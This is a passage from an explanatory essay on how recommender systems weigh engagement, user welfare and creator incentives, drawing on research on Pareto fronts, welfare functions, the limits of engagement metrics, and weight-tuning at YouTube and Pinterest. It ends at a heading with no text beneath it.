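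But a policy can be best for some weights without the designer choosing it. With equal weights, both extremes and the coin toss score 5, so the designer has no reason to prefer the toss. With *w* at 0.51, the designer chooses (10, 0) every time. A designer who wants an even split has to specify it in some other way. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the achievable averages as a solid with flat faces. A designer with linear weights can always find a best policy at one of its corners, and the other Pareto-optimal points are mixtures of corners.

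The reply also assumes that averages are good enough. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) notes that researchers usually define the Pareto front on expected returns. If the user quits after any day with a payoff below 3, a daily coin toss has a 50% chance of driving them away on the first day, whereas (4, 4) never does. Averages are a fair guide for a feed that shows someone thousands of posts, but a poor one when the designer tosses the coin once and keeps to the result for years, or when the system recommends a mortgage.

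Choosing the weights is hard even when some set of weights would give the right answer. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) observe in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that people must judge hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing between actual alternatives. The choice is harder still when a committee has to agree. The survey describes an alternative in which software discards the policies that would not be best under any weights, and people choose from the rest.

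### Guaranteeing a minimum

A platform may decide that no creator should fall below a certain level of exposure. Roijers and colleagues stress that such a constraint takes priority over ordinary goals. Any policy that meets all the constraints ranks above any policy that breaks one, however well the latter performs on other goals.

A constraint can still act like a weight. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 recommendations a day and must give at least 200 of them to a small creator. It starts with the users who mind least, so the first recommendation lowers users' utility by 0.001 points, the second by 0.002 and so on, up to 0.2 for the 200th. Economists call this last figure the constraint's shadow price, which is the utility users would gain if the platform lowered the minimum by one. A designer with no minimum who valued each recommendation of this creator at 0.2 points would also stop at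 200.

The two methods give different results when conditions change. If tastes shift and the loss to users from each recommendation doubles, a designer with a fixed weight of 0.2 stops at 100 recommendations. A designer with the minimum still gives the creator 200, and the shadow price rises to 0.4. If the creator becomes popular enough to get 300 recommendations unaided, the shadow price falls to zero, while a fixed weight would continue to promote the creator's work. A constraint therefore acts like a weight that adjusts to conditions, and it protects the creator without limiting the loss to users.

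Sometimes no choice of weights leads to the same decision as a constraint. Suppose a designer must choose between user and business payoffs of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the designer maximises the user's payoff while guaranteeing the business at least 3, they choose (4, 4), which no weighted sum selects.

### When users need creators

The example with two creators and eight users has a minimum of this kind, because a creator leaves after serving fewer than four users in a period. Boutilier and colleagues adapted it from *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020). They give no utilities, so suppose that each user gets 10 points per period from their favourite creator. Five users prefer the first creator, P1, and three prefer the second, P2. The three who prefer P2 get 7 points from P1. One of the five who prefer P1 is nearly indifferent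 and gets 9 from P2.

Matching all users to their favourites gives a total of 80 in the first period but only 50 + 21 = 71 in each later period, once P2 has left. Sending the nearly indifferent user to P2 instead gives 79 in every period, which is 1 point less in the first period and 8 points more in each later one.

The original example has six users and three creators, who each need two users. The third creator has only one, so the system moves a user there from the second. The second creator is then one short, so the system has to move another user there from the first. Mladenov and colleagues write the difference in tastes as a small number ε. If ε is 0.1, each of the two moved users loses 0.2 points per period, and the long-run total is 9.8 instead of 8.2.

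The objective in both examples counts only users, so the designer keeps creators only because users would miss them. Valuing creators for their own sake could lead to a different choice if the platform learned to generate videos that suit P2's three users just as well. Boutilier and colleagues think it "not far-fetched" that a recommender might make content itself. Letting P2 go and returning every user to their favourite kind of work would then give a total of 80, against 79 if P2 stays. A designer who counts only users would let P2 go, but one who also adds more than 1 point for each human creator who stays would keep P2.

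A weight on the size of creators' audiences may not help P2. In the original situation, each creator serves four requests if both stay, and P1 serves all eight if P2 leaves, so the total is the same. Boutilier and colleagues write that creators' total engagement rises when P2 stays, but this is true only if users engage less with work that suits them less. To favour P2 for its own sake, the designer must either value the presence of a creator or give an extra viewer more weight for a small creator than for a large one.

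These examples show what a far-sighted designer who wants to benefit users would do, but they are not evidence that far-sighted designers want to benefit users. Mladenov and colleagues assume that, over long horizons, a platform gets the most engagement by maximising user utility, which is close to what Herlihy and colleagues need to establish for their claim.

### The total or the worst-off

A rule for combining people's utilities into one score is a social welfare function. The utilitarian function is the plain sum. The best-known egalitarian one, maxmin, scores an outcome by the utility of the person who is worst off. In the two-creator example, whether they agree depends on how much the user whom the system moves gets from P2:

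| Moved user's utility from P2 | Total if P2 stays | Total if P2 leaves | Lowest utility if P2 stays | Lowest utility if P2 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 79 | 71 | 9 | 7 |
| 6 | 76 | 71 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 70.5 | 71 | 0.5 | 7 |

Both rules favour keeping P2 at 9 and letting it go at 0.5. At 6 they disagree, and the egalitarian rule favours letting P2 go because keeping it would put the whole loss on one person. If all five of P1's fans got 6 from P2 and took turns, each would average 9.2, and an egalitarian rule applied to averages would also favour keeping P2.

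Both rules have well-known drawbacks. A utilitarian designer may impose a large loss on one person for a small gain in the total. In another example from Mladenov and colleagues, again with ε at 0.1, the policy that maximises the total raises it from 5.4 to 5.5 but increases the largest loss to any user from 0.1 to 0.8. An egalitarian designer may forgo large gains for millions of users to help one who dislikes nearly everything. Boutilier and colleagues describe a compromise that maximises the sum but limits how much any person can lose compared with some baseline. Another compromise is to add up the square roots of people's utilities, so that gains count for more for people who have less. With the earlier payoffs, (4, 4) then scores 4 and each extreme scores about 3.2.

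An egalitarian has to reject at least one assumption of Harsanyi's theorem. In the earlier coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), an egalitarian who looks at average payoffs scores each extreme at 0 and the toss at 5, so the toss is better than either of its possible results. This violates independence, which is part of expected utility theory. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains independence as the principle that adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others does not change which is better. An egalitarian who looks at final results instead scores the toss at 0, since someone always ends up with nothing, and prefers (4, 4). But both parties expect more from the toss, so this preference violates assumption 3.

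Whether that counts against egalitarians is disputed. Greaves cites the economist Peter Diamond, who in 1967 questioned whether expected utility theory should govern the overall ranking. Diamond thought that when two people have equal claims to a benefit, tossing a coin for it can be fairer than handing it to one of them. A designer who gives both people equal weight is indifferent between these options.

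Every function of this kind leaves out concerns that don't appear in any one person's utility. Boutilier and colleagues use the example of filter bubbles, in which groups of users see entirely different material. It hardly matters if one group hears only electro-house and another only indie folk, but if the groups see different accounts of an important public issue, each user may be satisfied while public debate suffers. A designer who cares about this has to add a separate term, such as a reward for some overlap in what people see.

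Something similar can happen with a single user. If a music service adds up how much someone likes each song, the highest-scoring playlist is their favourite song on repeat. To avoid this, the service has to estimate the value of the whole sequence.

### What impossibility theorems show

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet five modest-looking conditions at once. The method must work for any set of rankings, produce a complete and consistent ranking, follow unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and let no single person dictate the result. This might suggest that every designer objective is arbitrary.

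Arrow's impossibility result covers methods that use only the order in which people rank the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the impossibility to the lack of comparisons between people. If one can compare the size of people's gains, the utilitarian sum meets all five of Arrow's conditions, and if one can compare their levels of welfare, so does maxmin. Sen showed that the impossibility remains even with precise numbers for each person if one cannot compare those numbers across people.

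A recommender's weighted sum depends heavily on how the platform makes users' utilities comparable. From a click, the platform mostly learns that someone preferred one item to others. It could set each person's favourite option at 1 and least favourite at 0, but then removing the item everyone likes least can reverse the order of the others. Suppose two users value items x, y and z at 1, 0.9 and 0, and a third values them at 0.5, 1 and 0. Item y wins with 2.8 points to x's 2.5. If the platform removes z and rescales, the first two users value x at 1 and y at 0, the third has the reverse, and x wins by 2 to 1. Arrow's condition on pairs rules out this kind of reversal.

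Boutilier and colleagues take Arrow's theorem to show that no universal welfare function rests on indisputable principles. They add that aggregation still works, although any method without a dictator will give an unreasonable result for some set of preferences. A designer therefore has reason to test its function on cases that might produce such results. The theorem also raises the question of who should choose the function, since the users and creators made worse off by it may not agree with the designer.

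A platform could choose an excellent welfare function and still fail to maximize it because of how it pays creators. In *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) study payment schemes in which more relevant work earns at least as much as less relevant work, and the total payout never falls when a creator's work becomes more relevant. Many platforms pay in roughly this way. Yao and colleagues prove that, in some natural settings, any such scheme leads creators to crowd towards the majority's tastes and neglect smaller groups. In a system that shows K items, this loses at least 1/K of the best possible welfare, or 20% if K is five. They also show that a platform can avoid this loss by reducing the total payout when too many creators compete for the same audience.

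## Do the measured signals track what is good for users?

Herlihy and colleagues assume that a designer's objective correlates with user utility. When that objective consists mostly of predicted engagement, the assumption holds only if people tend to engage with what is good for them.

Some evidence suggests that the measured signals track what is good for users. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that in experiments, people whose feeds rank posts by predicted engagement consistently show substantially higher long-run retention than people with chronological feeds. People probably wouldn't keep returning to something they found worthless. But a chronological feed doesn't select posts for quality, so it is a weak baseline, and beating it doesn't mean that increasing engagement further would also help users.

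### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers a platform that only wants to make its users happy but judges their happiness by how long they stay. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more chips, or may hope the host will take the bowl away.

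In their model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen and may want one more. The deliberate self has the user's considered interests at heart and decides whether to open the app at all. A session works as follows:

1. The deliberate self estimates the value of the whole session, including any part it won't control, and visits only if the total is not negative.
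2. While the user is interested, each item gives an average value $\bar v$ and costs *W*, which is what the user could have gained by doing something else. After each item, the user remains interested with probability *q*.
3. Once the interest has gone, further items give nothing but still cost *W*. The deliberate self would like to leave, but each item has a probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive self, which then moves straight on to the next one.

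If the user visits, the expected utility *S* and the expected number of items *T* are

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose that $\bar v$ is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. The user's interest lasts for five items on average, which are worth 10 points in total. The rest depends on how compulsive the content is:

| *p* | Items watched | Of which unwanted | Utility |
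|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As *p* rises, the platform sees sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits. The longest session the user will put up with is 15 items, and it leaves them with no net benefit.

Now suppose the platform instead finds better videos, which hold the user's interest for nine items without any compulsion. The session is the same length, but it is worth 18 points instead of 6. An experiment that recorded only session length would show the same result in both cases.

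Engagement can mislead a platform even when users aren't watching compulsively. If one series of instructional videos takes ten items to explain what a better series explains in five, and each of the ten is worth only 1.5, users get half the value from a session that is twice as long.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximizing engagement is fairly safe if no content is very compulsive and all content has about the same value per item. In the example, if *p* never exceeds 0.1 and $\bar v$ stays within 0.1 of 3, the user loses at most about 1.3 points out of roughly 10. But the platform can't observe *p* or $\bar v$, so it needs other evidence that these conditions hold.

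The model defines a person's good by the deliberate self's view. Someone who thinks impulsive pleasures also count might dispute this. The model also assumes that people foresee how much they will overconsume. Field experiments have measured self-control problems on social media, and a user who underestimated *p* could keep visiting even though each session left them worse off.

### Why a positive correlation can fail

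The same qualities often make content both compulsive and enjoyable. Suppose the value of each item in the example is 3 + *p* instead of 3. As *p* rises from 0 to about 0.55, sessions grow from 5 to 6.2 items and utility from 10 to 11.5. A platform that tested changes within this range would correctly find that longer sessions went with higher utility. If it then kept raising *p*, sessions would grow to almost 20 items while utility fell to zero.

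A similar problem can arise when a platform only chooses among items that already exist. Imagine a catalogue of 100 videos:

| Number of videos | Engagement | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1 |
| 38 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | −5 |

Across the whole catalogue, the correlation between engagement and utility is about 0.54. A random video has an average utility of 2.4, and a random choice from the 40 most engaging videos raises the average to 4.5. But if the platform always picks from the two most engaging videos, utility falls to −5. A recommender that chooses a page from 2,000 candidates shows users only the extreme top of the engagement ranking, so the correlation across the catalogue is a poor guide to what they get from it.

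A weak correlation alone does not cause this reversal. If engagement and utility follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.1, an item whose engagement is three standard deviations above average has an expected utility 0.3 standard deviations above average. Optimizing engagement then helps users slightly. It harms them only if the relationship is different among the items with the highest engagement, or if the optimization changes what those items are. Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target, covers both cases.

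The correlation between likes and quality differed between two studies of health videos. *The quality and reliability of short videos about depression on TikTok (Douyin)* found a rank correlation of 0.36 between a video's likes and its score on a general quality scale. *Quality, reliability, and stigmatizing content of sexual and gender minority health videos* found only 0.10 on the same type of scale, and 0.08 between likes and medical accuracy. Both results mildly support the premise that likes track quality, but neither shows what would happen if a platform promoted only the most-liked videos.

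### Creators who compete for engagement

Creators also respond to the ranking. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) study a game in which two or more creators each make one item and decide how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as clickbait. Both increase engagement, but tricks do so with less effort and make users worse off, while quality makes them better off. The platform shows each user the most engaging of the items that the user would rather watch than leave the platform.

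In a simple case, tricks take no effort, a user's utility is 1 + quality − tricks, and engagement is quality + tricks. A creator with no quality and no tricks gives the user a utility of 1. Adding one unit of tricks raises engagement from 0 to 1 and lowers utility to 0, and the user still watches. A rival who adds 0.5 units of quality can use 1.5 units of tricks without losing the user, which brings engagement to 2 and leaves utility at 0. Competition improves quality, but creators offset each improvement with more tricks.

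If the platform instead recommends items at random, creators gain nothing from quality or tricks, so they make no effort and the user gets a utility of 1.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking always leaves users worse off than random recommendation if all users are alike and items made without effort have positive utility. If such items have no positive utility, users get zero utility under both methods. When there are two kinds of users with different tolerance for tricks, either method can be better for users. Engagement ranking can therefore be worse than random recommendation, but the theorem doesn't show that it usually is. Random recommendation does well in the first case because even items made without effort are worth watching. It would lose this advantage on a platform where most such items were spam.

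In the game, a platform that cares only about engagement can also have a reason to reward quality. When there are enough kinds of users and their tolerances differ enough, each creator targets one kind and invests little, and the platform would get more engagement by ranking on quality. If users are all alike, ranking on engagement yields at least as much engagement as ranking on quality. The platform would still need a way to measure quality.

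When users in the model are identical, the average quality of what they watch rises as tricks take less effort, because creators can put more of their effort into quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that publishing ranking rules, as Twitter did, could raise quality in this way, since creators would no longer have to work out how to game them. But when tricks take no effort, users get zero utility despite the higher quality.

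Survey data on tweets give weak support to the prediction that quality and tricks go together. With an author's anger treated as a trick and a tweet's likes as a measure of quality, the correlation was 0.13 in engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. But likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the pattern may only mean that anger attracts likes.

### What Twitter's users wanted to see

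A more direct test is to ask people about the posts a platform picks for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order, rated the emotions in each tweet and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

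The table gives the difference between the engagement ranking and the chronological feed, in standard deviations:

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets that the engagement ranking selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they made readers think worse of those opponents. However, readers felt slightly happier with the engagement ranking overall.

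These results fit the premise only on average. Across all tweets, people very slightly preferred the engagement ranking's choices, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the service. A designer looking only at time spent would therefore have seen an improvement and missed that people liked the ranking's political selections less.

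Survey answers can also differ from utility. Someone may say they don't want an upsetting post that contains news they need, and economists generally trust what people choose over what they say. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts that it has shown them.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap with a different measure. They asked 715 American X users about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and independence, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts from September and October 2024. Users' own values had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values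 that the algorithm promoted from among those posts. The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

The cause may be the kind of engagement that X rewards. People's likes and reposts generally matched their values, but their replies did so much less, and for Democrats the correlation between replies and values was slightly negative. If people often reply in order to argue, a formula that rewards replies will show them more posts to argue with. X's formula of August 2026 still gave a predicted reply ten times the weight of a like. The evidence is thin, though, because replies made up only 6.8% of the 961 labeled engagement events. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation needs a causal test.

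### Choosing weights for imperfect signals

If some signals are better than others, a designer can change the weights instead of abandoning engagement. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) derives the best weights in a model with one user and two producers, where the user benefits if the better item ranks first. These weights depend on three properties of each type of response. Value-faithfulness is how much more likely the user is to respond that way to the better item than to the worse one. Noise is the variance in the platform's prediction of the response, which tends to be higher when data are scarce. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for a producer to increase the response without improving the item.

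The best weight for the user is proportional to value-faithfulness divided by variance:

$$w_j\propto\frac{\mathrm{VF}_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

Suppose predicted survey answers favor the better item by 0.4 on average and predicted clicks favor it by only 0.1. Few people answer surveys, so the survey prediction has a variance of 0.16, while the click prediction has a variance of 0.01. Dividing each average difference by its variance gives 2.5 for surveys and 10 for clicks, so clicks should get four times the weight of survey answers, even though they favor the better item by less. Either signal alone would rank the better item first about 76% of the time. Combining them with the best weights raises this to 84%.

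Producers want something different, because they would like to spend less effort on manipulation:

| Change in a signal | Best weight for the user | Best weight for producers |
|---|---|---|
| More value-faithful | rises | rises |
| Noisier | falls | may rise or fall |
| Harder to manipulate | stays the same | rises |

Noise has a mixed effect on producers because they have little reason to manipulate a ranking that is mostly luck, or one that the better item is almost sure to win. Manipulation doesn't affect the user in this model because both producers do the same amount, which cancels out, and it doesn't change the value of the items. Where manipulation makes the items worse, as Immorlica and colleagues assume, users would also benefit from signals that are hard to manipulate.

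Milli, Pierson and Garg tested their formula on a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They used only links with at least 100,000 views in a given month of 2017. Facebook users could react to a post with a like, love, haha, wow, sorry or anger. The researchers assumed that a "love" was worth one unit of utility and valued each other reaction by its correlation with "love". They estimated weights from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's links.

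The links their formula ranked highest had more value by this measure than the top links under Facebook's own weights, which counted each reaction other than a like as five likes. They also had more value than the top links from a formula that used value-faithfulness but ignored noise. Their formula's top links contained less misinformation and came from higher-quality websites, although the formula was not designed to achieve either.

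This last result is the most persuasive because its measures came from fact-checkers and outside ratings of websites. The gain in user value depends on the assumption that "love" shows what people value, but people can love a heart-warming story that is false. The test was also a reconstruction from old data with the same ranking for everyone, so users never saw the new order and producers could not respond to it.

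### Asking users and rating content

Many platforms now ask some users about individual posts, train a model to predict the answers, and use the predictions in ranking. According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed at a workshop that this can improve retention. Two Pinterest employees quoted in MediaPost's *Pinterest Shares Ranking Secrets* warn that optimizing purely for engagement can surface low-quality or even harmful content. Pinterest engineers also say that clickbait brings "limited long-term engagement", which is one reason they train their system on surveys. These people know the systems well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than a published experiment.

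Ranking by survey answers has side effects too. Milli, Carroll and colleagues re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated, putting the ones the person wanted to see at the top. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without giving people more posts from their own side. A platform would have far more than 20 tweets to choose from, so the side effect might be smaller in practice.

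Another approach is to rank content by ratings of the content itself. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment that compared an engagement ranking, a chronological feed and a new ranking. The new ranking demoted people who post extremely often and posts likely to be toxic, and promoted posts likely to lead to constructive discussion. The researchers analyzed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The new ranking reduced exposure to toxic content, and participants enjoyed the platform as much as before.

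It is less clear whether such changes hurt the firm. Milli, Carroll and colleagues cite an experiment on Twitter in which lowering the rank of posts hostile to political opponents did not reduce liking or sharing. But ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) links toxic posts to higher engagement, which a firm that sells advertising has reason to want.

A small survey can also help a platform decide how far to trust its engagement data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and compulsive. They also suggest inserting reminders to take a break. Someone who is still interested will carry on, so if many people leave at the reminder, they were probably staying on impulse.

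### Watching whether users come back

In the two-selves model, the deliberate self decides whether to visit, so visits carry information that session length doesn't. Suppose two users both value items at 3 points each and stay interested for five items. The first gives up 1 point per item by being on the platform, and the second gives up 2. If nothing is compulsive, both visit and they watch ten items between them. If the platform raises *p* to 0.75, each session includes three unwanted items. The second user would now lose a point by visiting and stays away, while the first watches eight items. Average session length among visitors rises from five items to eight, even though the platform has lost one of its two users.

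Total engagement can rise despite this loss. At a *p* of 0.9, the remaining user watches 14 items, more than both users watched together before, but gains only 1 point. The number of visitors falls when the second user leaves, but it doesn't reflect the drop in the remaining user's benefit from 10 points to 1, because a visit shows only that someone expects the platform to be at least as good as their alternative.

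Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use the timing of return visits to distinguish useful content from content that is gratifying but worthless. They assume that worthless content makes people more likely to return only for a short while, whereas useful content has a lasting effect. Suppose that a clickbait video raises a user's rate of visits by 0.3 a day, an effect that halves every day, while a useful video raises it by 0.05 a day, an effect that halves every 30 days. On the first day, the clickbait brings about 0.2 extra visits and the useful video 0.05. In total, the clickbait eventually brings about 0.4 extra visits and the useful video 2.2. With enough data on when people return, a platform could estimate the two effects separately and rank content by the lasting one. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on simulated data that had their assumption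 built in.

The lasting effect is hard to measure on a real platform. Netflix had trouble attributing changes in retention to its recommender, and attributing a return visit weeks later to one video among hundreds is even harder. The workshop's view that using surveys can improve retention is some evidence that survey responses and retention agree, at least for the changes platforms have tried.

People may also come back out of habit, or because their friends are there, without thinking that the service is good for them. A designer who aims at return visits also has an incentive to produce them by means other than better content. For example, a system that learned from only a few weeks of return visits might well have sent Facebook's extra notifications.

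## Why do the weights change over time?

A formula that suits users one year may suit them badly the next, because people, posts and prediction models all change. Herlihy and colleagues allow the designer's weights to be non-stationary, an assumption that covers several very different events. A firm may recalculate its weights to keep results steady, or let software set them by learning from users' behavior. It may change its goals. Or it may treat users worse once they can no longer easily leave. Any of these could produce the same change in a published weight, but they affect users differently.

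### Keeping the results steady

A weight multiplies a prediction, so its effect depends on the model that makes the prediction. Suppose replies have a weight of 5, and a new model predicts half the old reply probability for every post. Replies now add half as much to each score, as if the weight had fallen to 2.5. To keep the old order, engineers would have to raise the weight to 10. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, a paper from Pinterest, says that firms often refresh the ranking model but leave the weights unchanged for long periods, so they become outdated.

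YouTube has automated the adjustment, as Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *ACT*. The company wants to maximize a primary metric while keeping several secondary metrics above minimum levels, called guardrails. Each secondary metric has a weight $w_i$ in the ranking formula, and ACT looks for the smallest weights that satisfy every guardrail:

$$\min_W \|W\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad S_i(W)\ge\epsilon_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

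Here $S_i(W)$ is the level of metric *i* when YouTube ranks with the weights *W*, and $\epsilon_i$ is its guardrail. The quantity to minimize is the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the ranking close to the one that the original scores would produce. The procedure has four steps:

1. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube picks two candidate videos at random, shows them in prominent places and records what the user does, such as liking one of them. Ordinary logs would be misleading here, because they contain mostly videos that the current formula favors.
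2. For a trial set of weights, ACT works out which video in each pair would have scored higher. It then averages the secondary measure, such as the share of videos liked, over these winners.
3. ACT repeats this for a grid of trial weights, discards those that miss a guardrail and keeps the smallest of the rest.
4. YouTube puts the new weights into use and runs the procedure again on a regular schedule, for example daily.

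In an invented example, the guardrail requires users to like at least 5% of the winning videos. The share is 4.6% with a weight of 0, 4.9% with 0.1, 5.1% with 0.2 and 5.3% with 0.3, so ACT sets the weight to 0.2. A month later, a better model picks videos that people like more often, and the share reaches 5.2% with a weight of 0, so ACT sets the weight to 0. An outsider might conclude that YouTube had stopped caring about likes, although its requirement hasn't changed.

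Chang and colleagues tested ACT on a model they had altered in a way known to lower a secondary metric. The metric fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with ACT. Simply retraining the production model typically moves the metric by 0.8%, so ACT removed most but not all of the disturbance. ACT's estimates from random pairs also predicted live results well, with a correlation of 0.82 across 100 past A/B tests.

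YouTube calculates separate weights for each experimental version of its system because a version might otherwise appear to improve the primary metric only because a secondary one had fallen. Steady secondary metrics also give creators stable incentives. But someone still has to choose the guardrails, and Chang and colleagues identify one of their two test metrics only as "a video property". If YouTube lowered a guardrail, ACT would apply the new policy just as it had applied the old one.

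### Letting software choose the weights

Other systems look for weights that increase an overall reward, such as retention, growth or revenue. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, treat a set of weights as an action and seek the one that brings the highest reward. The researchers, mainly from ShareChat, an Indian social media company, collected data by randomly varying the weights for 4.5 million users of a short-video platform over three weeks.

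They could then estimate how a new set of weights would perform by averaging these users' rewards, counting most heavily the users whose weights were close to the new set:

$$\hat V(\theta)=\frac{\sum_i \rho_i r_i}{\sum_i \rho_i},\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i)}{\pi_0(a_i)}$$

In this formula, $a_i$ is the set of weights that user *i* received and $r_i$ is the reward. The ratio $\rho_i$ is how likely the new policy θ is to use those weights, divided by how likely the random trial was to use them. Some sets look good only by luck, so the method subtracts an allowance for uncertainty before it chooses the best one.

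Retention was too noisy to use as a reward. The estimates were compatible with increases of up to 300%, which no change in ranking could achieve. Jeunen and colleagues therefore used a proxy they had built from past A/B tests. In a live test with 6.4 million users, the proxy rose by 0.04% to 0.27%, but retention didn't clearly change. In a test on another platform, with 10 million users and separate weights for each feed, retention rose by 0.01% to 0.25%. Jeunen and colleagues also expect the best weights to change over time, in which case a firm would have to keep experimenting.

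Pinterest has built two systems that choose weights separately for each request. Both use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, observes a reward and learns which actions work best in which circumstances, or "states". Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe the system for advertisements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*. The other is for the home feed, which shows "Pins", the images and links that users save.

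| | Advertisements, 2025 | Home feed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State | User's profile, such as age and gender; past activity; time and country | User's profile; recent actions; device and time |
| Action | One of 1,000 combinations of weights and a minimum revenue | One of 49 pairs of weights, for saving a Pin and for viewing related Pins |
| Reward | Estimated revenue plus estimated value to the user | Whether the user saved a Pin, and whether they saw a related Pin |
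| Random trials | At most 0.5% of requests | At most 1.25% of requests |
| Discount factor | 0 | 0 |

The advertising system estimates value to the user from the chances of a click, a click that lasts more than 30 seconds, and a "conversion", such as a purchase. In the part of the traffic where Pinterest used it, the click rate rose by 9.7% and the rate of long clicks by 7.7%, with no significant change in revenue. Yang and colleagues then changed the reward and ran the experiment again:

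| Reward | Revenue | Click rate | Long-click rate | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and user value, balanced separately for each type of campaign | −0.16% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |
| Revenue only | +0.23% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Revenue, clicks and long clicks, with the same balance for all campaigns | −1.29% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |

The learning method was the same each time, so the differences come from the objectives people gave it. When software learns the ranking weights, people make the value judgment by choosing the reward instead, and the reward has weights of its own. The first row gives a working example of a weight that is not strictly positive, since its reward gives user value a weight of zero when an advertiser pays simply for its ad to appear.

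The home-feed system leaves one judgment in view. For each pair of weights *a* in state *s*, a model estimates the chance of a save, $Q_{\text{save}}$, and the chance that the user sees a related Pin, $Q_{\text{rel}}$. The system then picks the pair with the highest value of

$$\alpha\,Q_{\text{rel}}(s,a)+(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{save}}(s,a)$$

Suppose one pair of weights gives a 10% chance of a save and a 40% chance of a related view, and another gives 12% and 33%. The system scores each pair as α times the chance of a related view plus (1 − α) times the chance of a save. When α is 0.2, the first pair scores 0.160 and the second 0.162, so the system chooses the second. When α is 0.3, the scores are 0.190 and 0.183, so it chooses the first. Managers can therefore change the policy by editing α, without retraining anything.

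To help with that choice, the engineers estimate the results for 25 values of α and plot the best available trade-offs between saves and related views. They call this chart a "governance artifact". In live tests, an α of 0.17 raised saves by 2.26% and lowered related views by 0.21%. An α of 0.24 raised saves by 0.66%, related views by 0.30%, and the share of sessions with at least one important positive action by 0.13%.

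Most of the benefit came from varying the weights between requests. The system's average weight on related views was 11.83, compared with the usual 9.1. When the engineers gave everyone these average weights, saves fell by 0.24%, while the system itself raised saves by 0.12% in the same comparison. One user's weights can therefore differ from one visit to the next while Pinterest's priorities stay the same.

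However, frequent changes to the weights don't show that the designer is far-sighted. Both Pinterest systems set the weights with a discount factor of zero, so they count only the immediate reward. Yang and colleagues write that they chose this value to imitate "a completely myopic agent". The people who define the reward or choose α may look further ahead. Both teams list longer-term effects as future work.

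At YouTube, software has also begun to write the reward. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes language-model agents that search user logs for promising signals, rewrite the reward code and test the results on live traffic. One agent added a signal for whether the user is actively engaging with the site, which raised the main company-wide metric by 0.05%. Another change adjusted four settings in two weeks, after engineers had spent months looking for values that would improve both of their main metrics. People supply the initial idea and review the results. The value judgment is now in the agents' instructions, which rank the company's metrics by importance.

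### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

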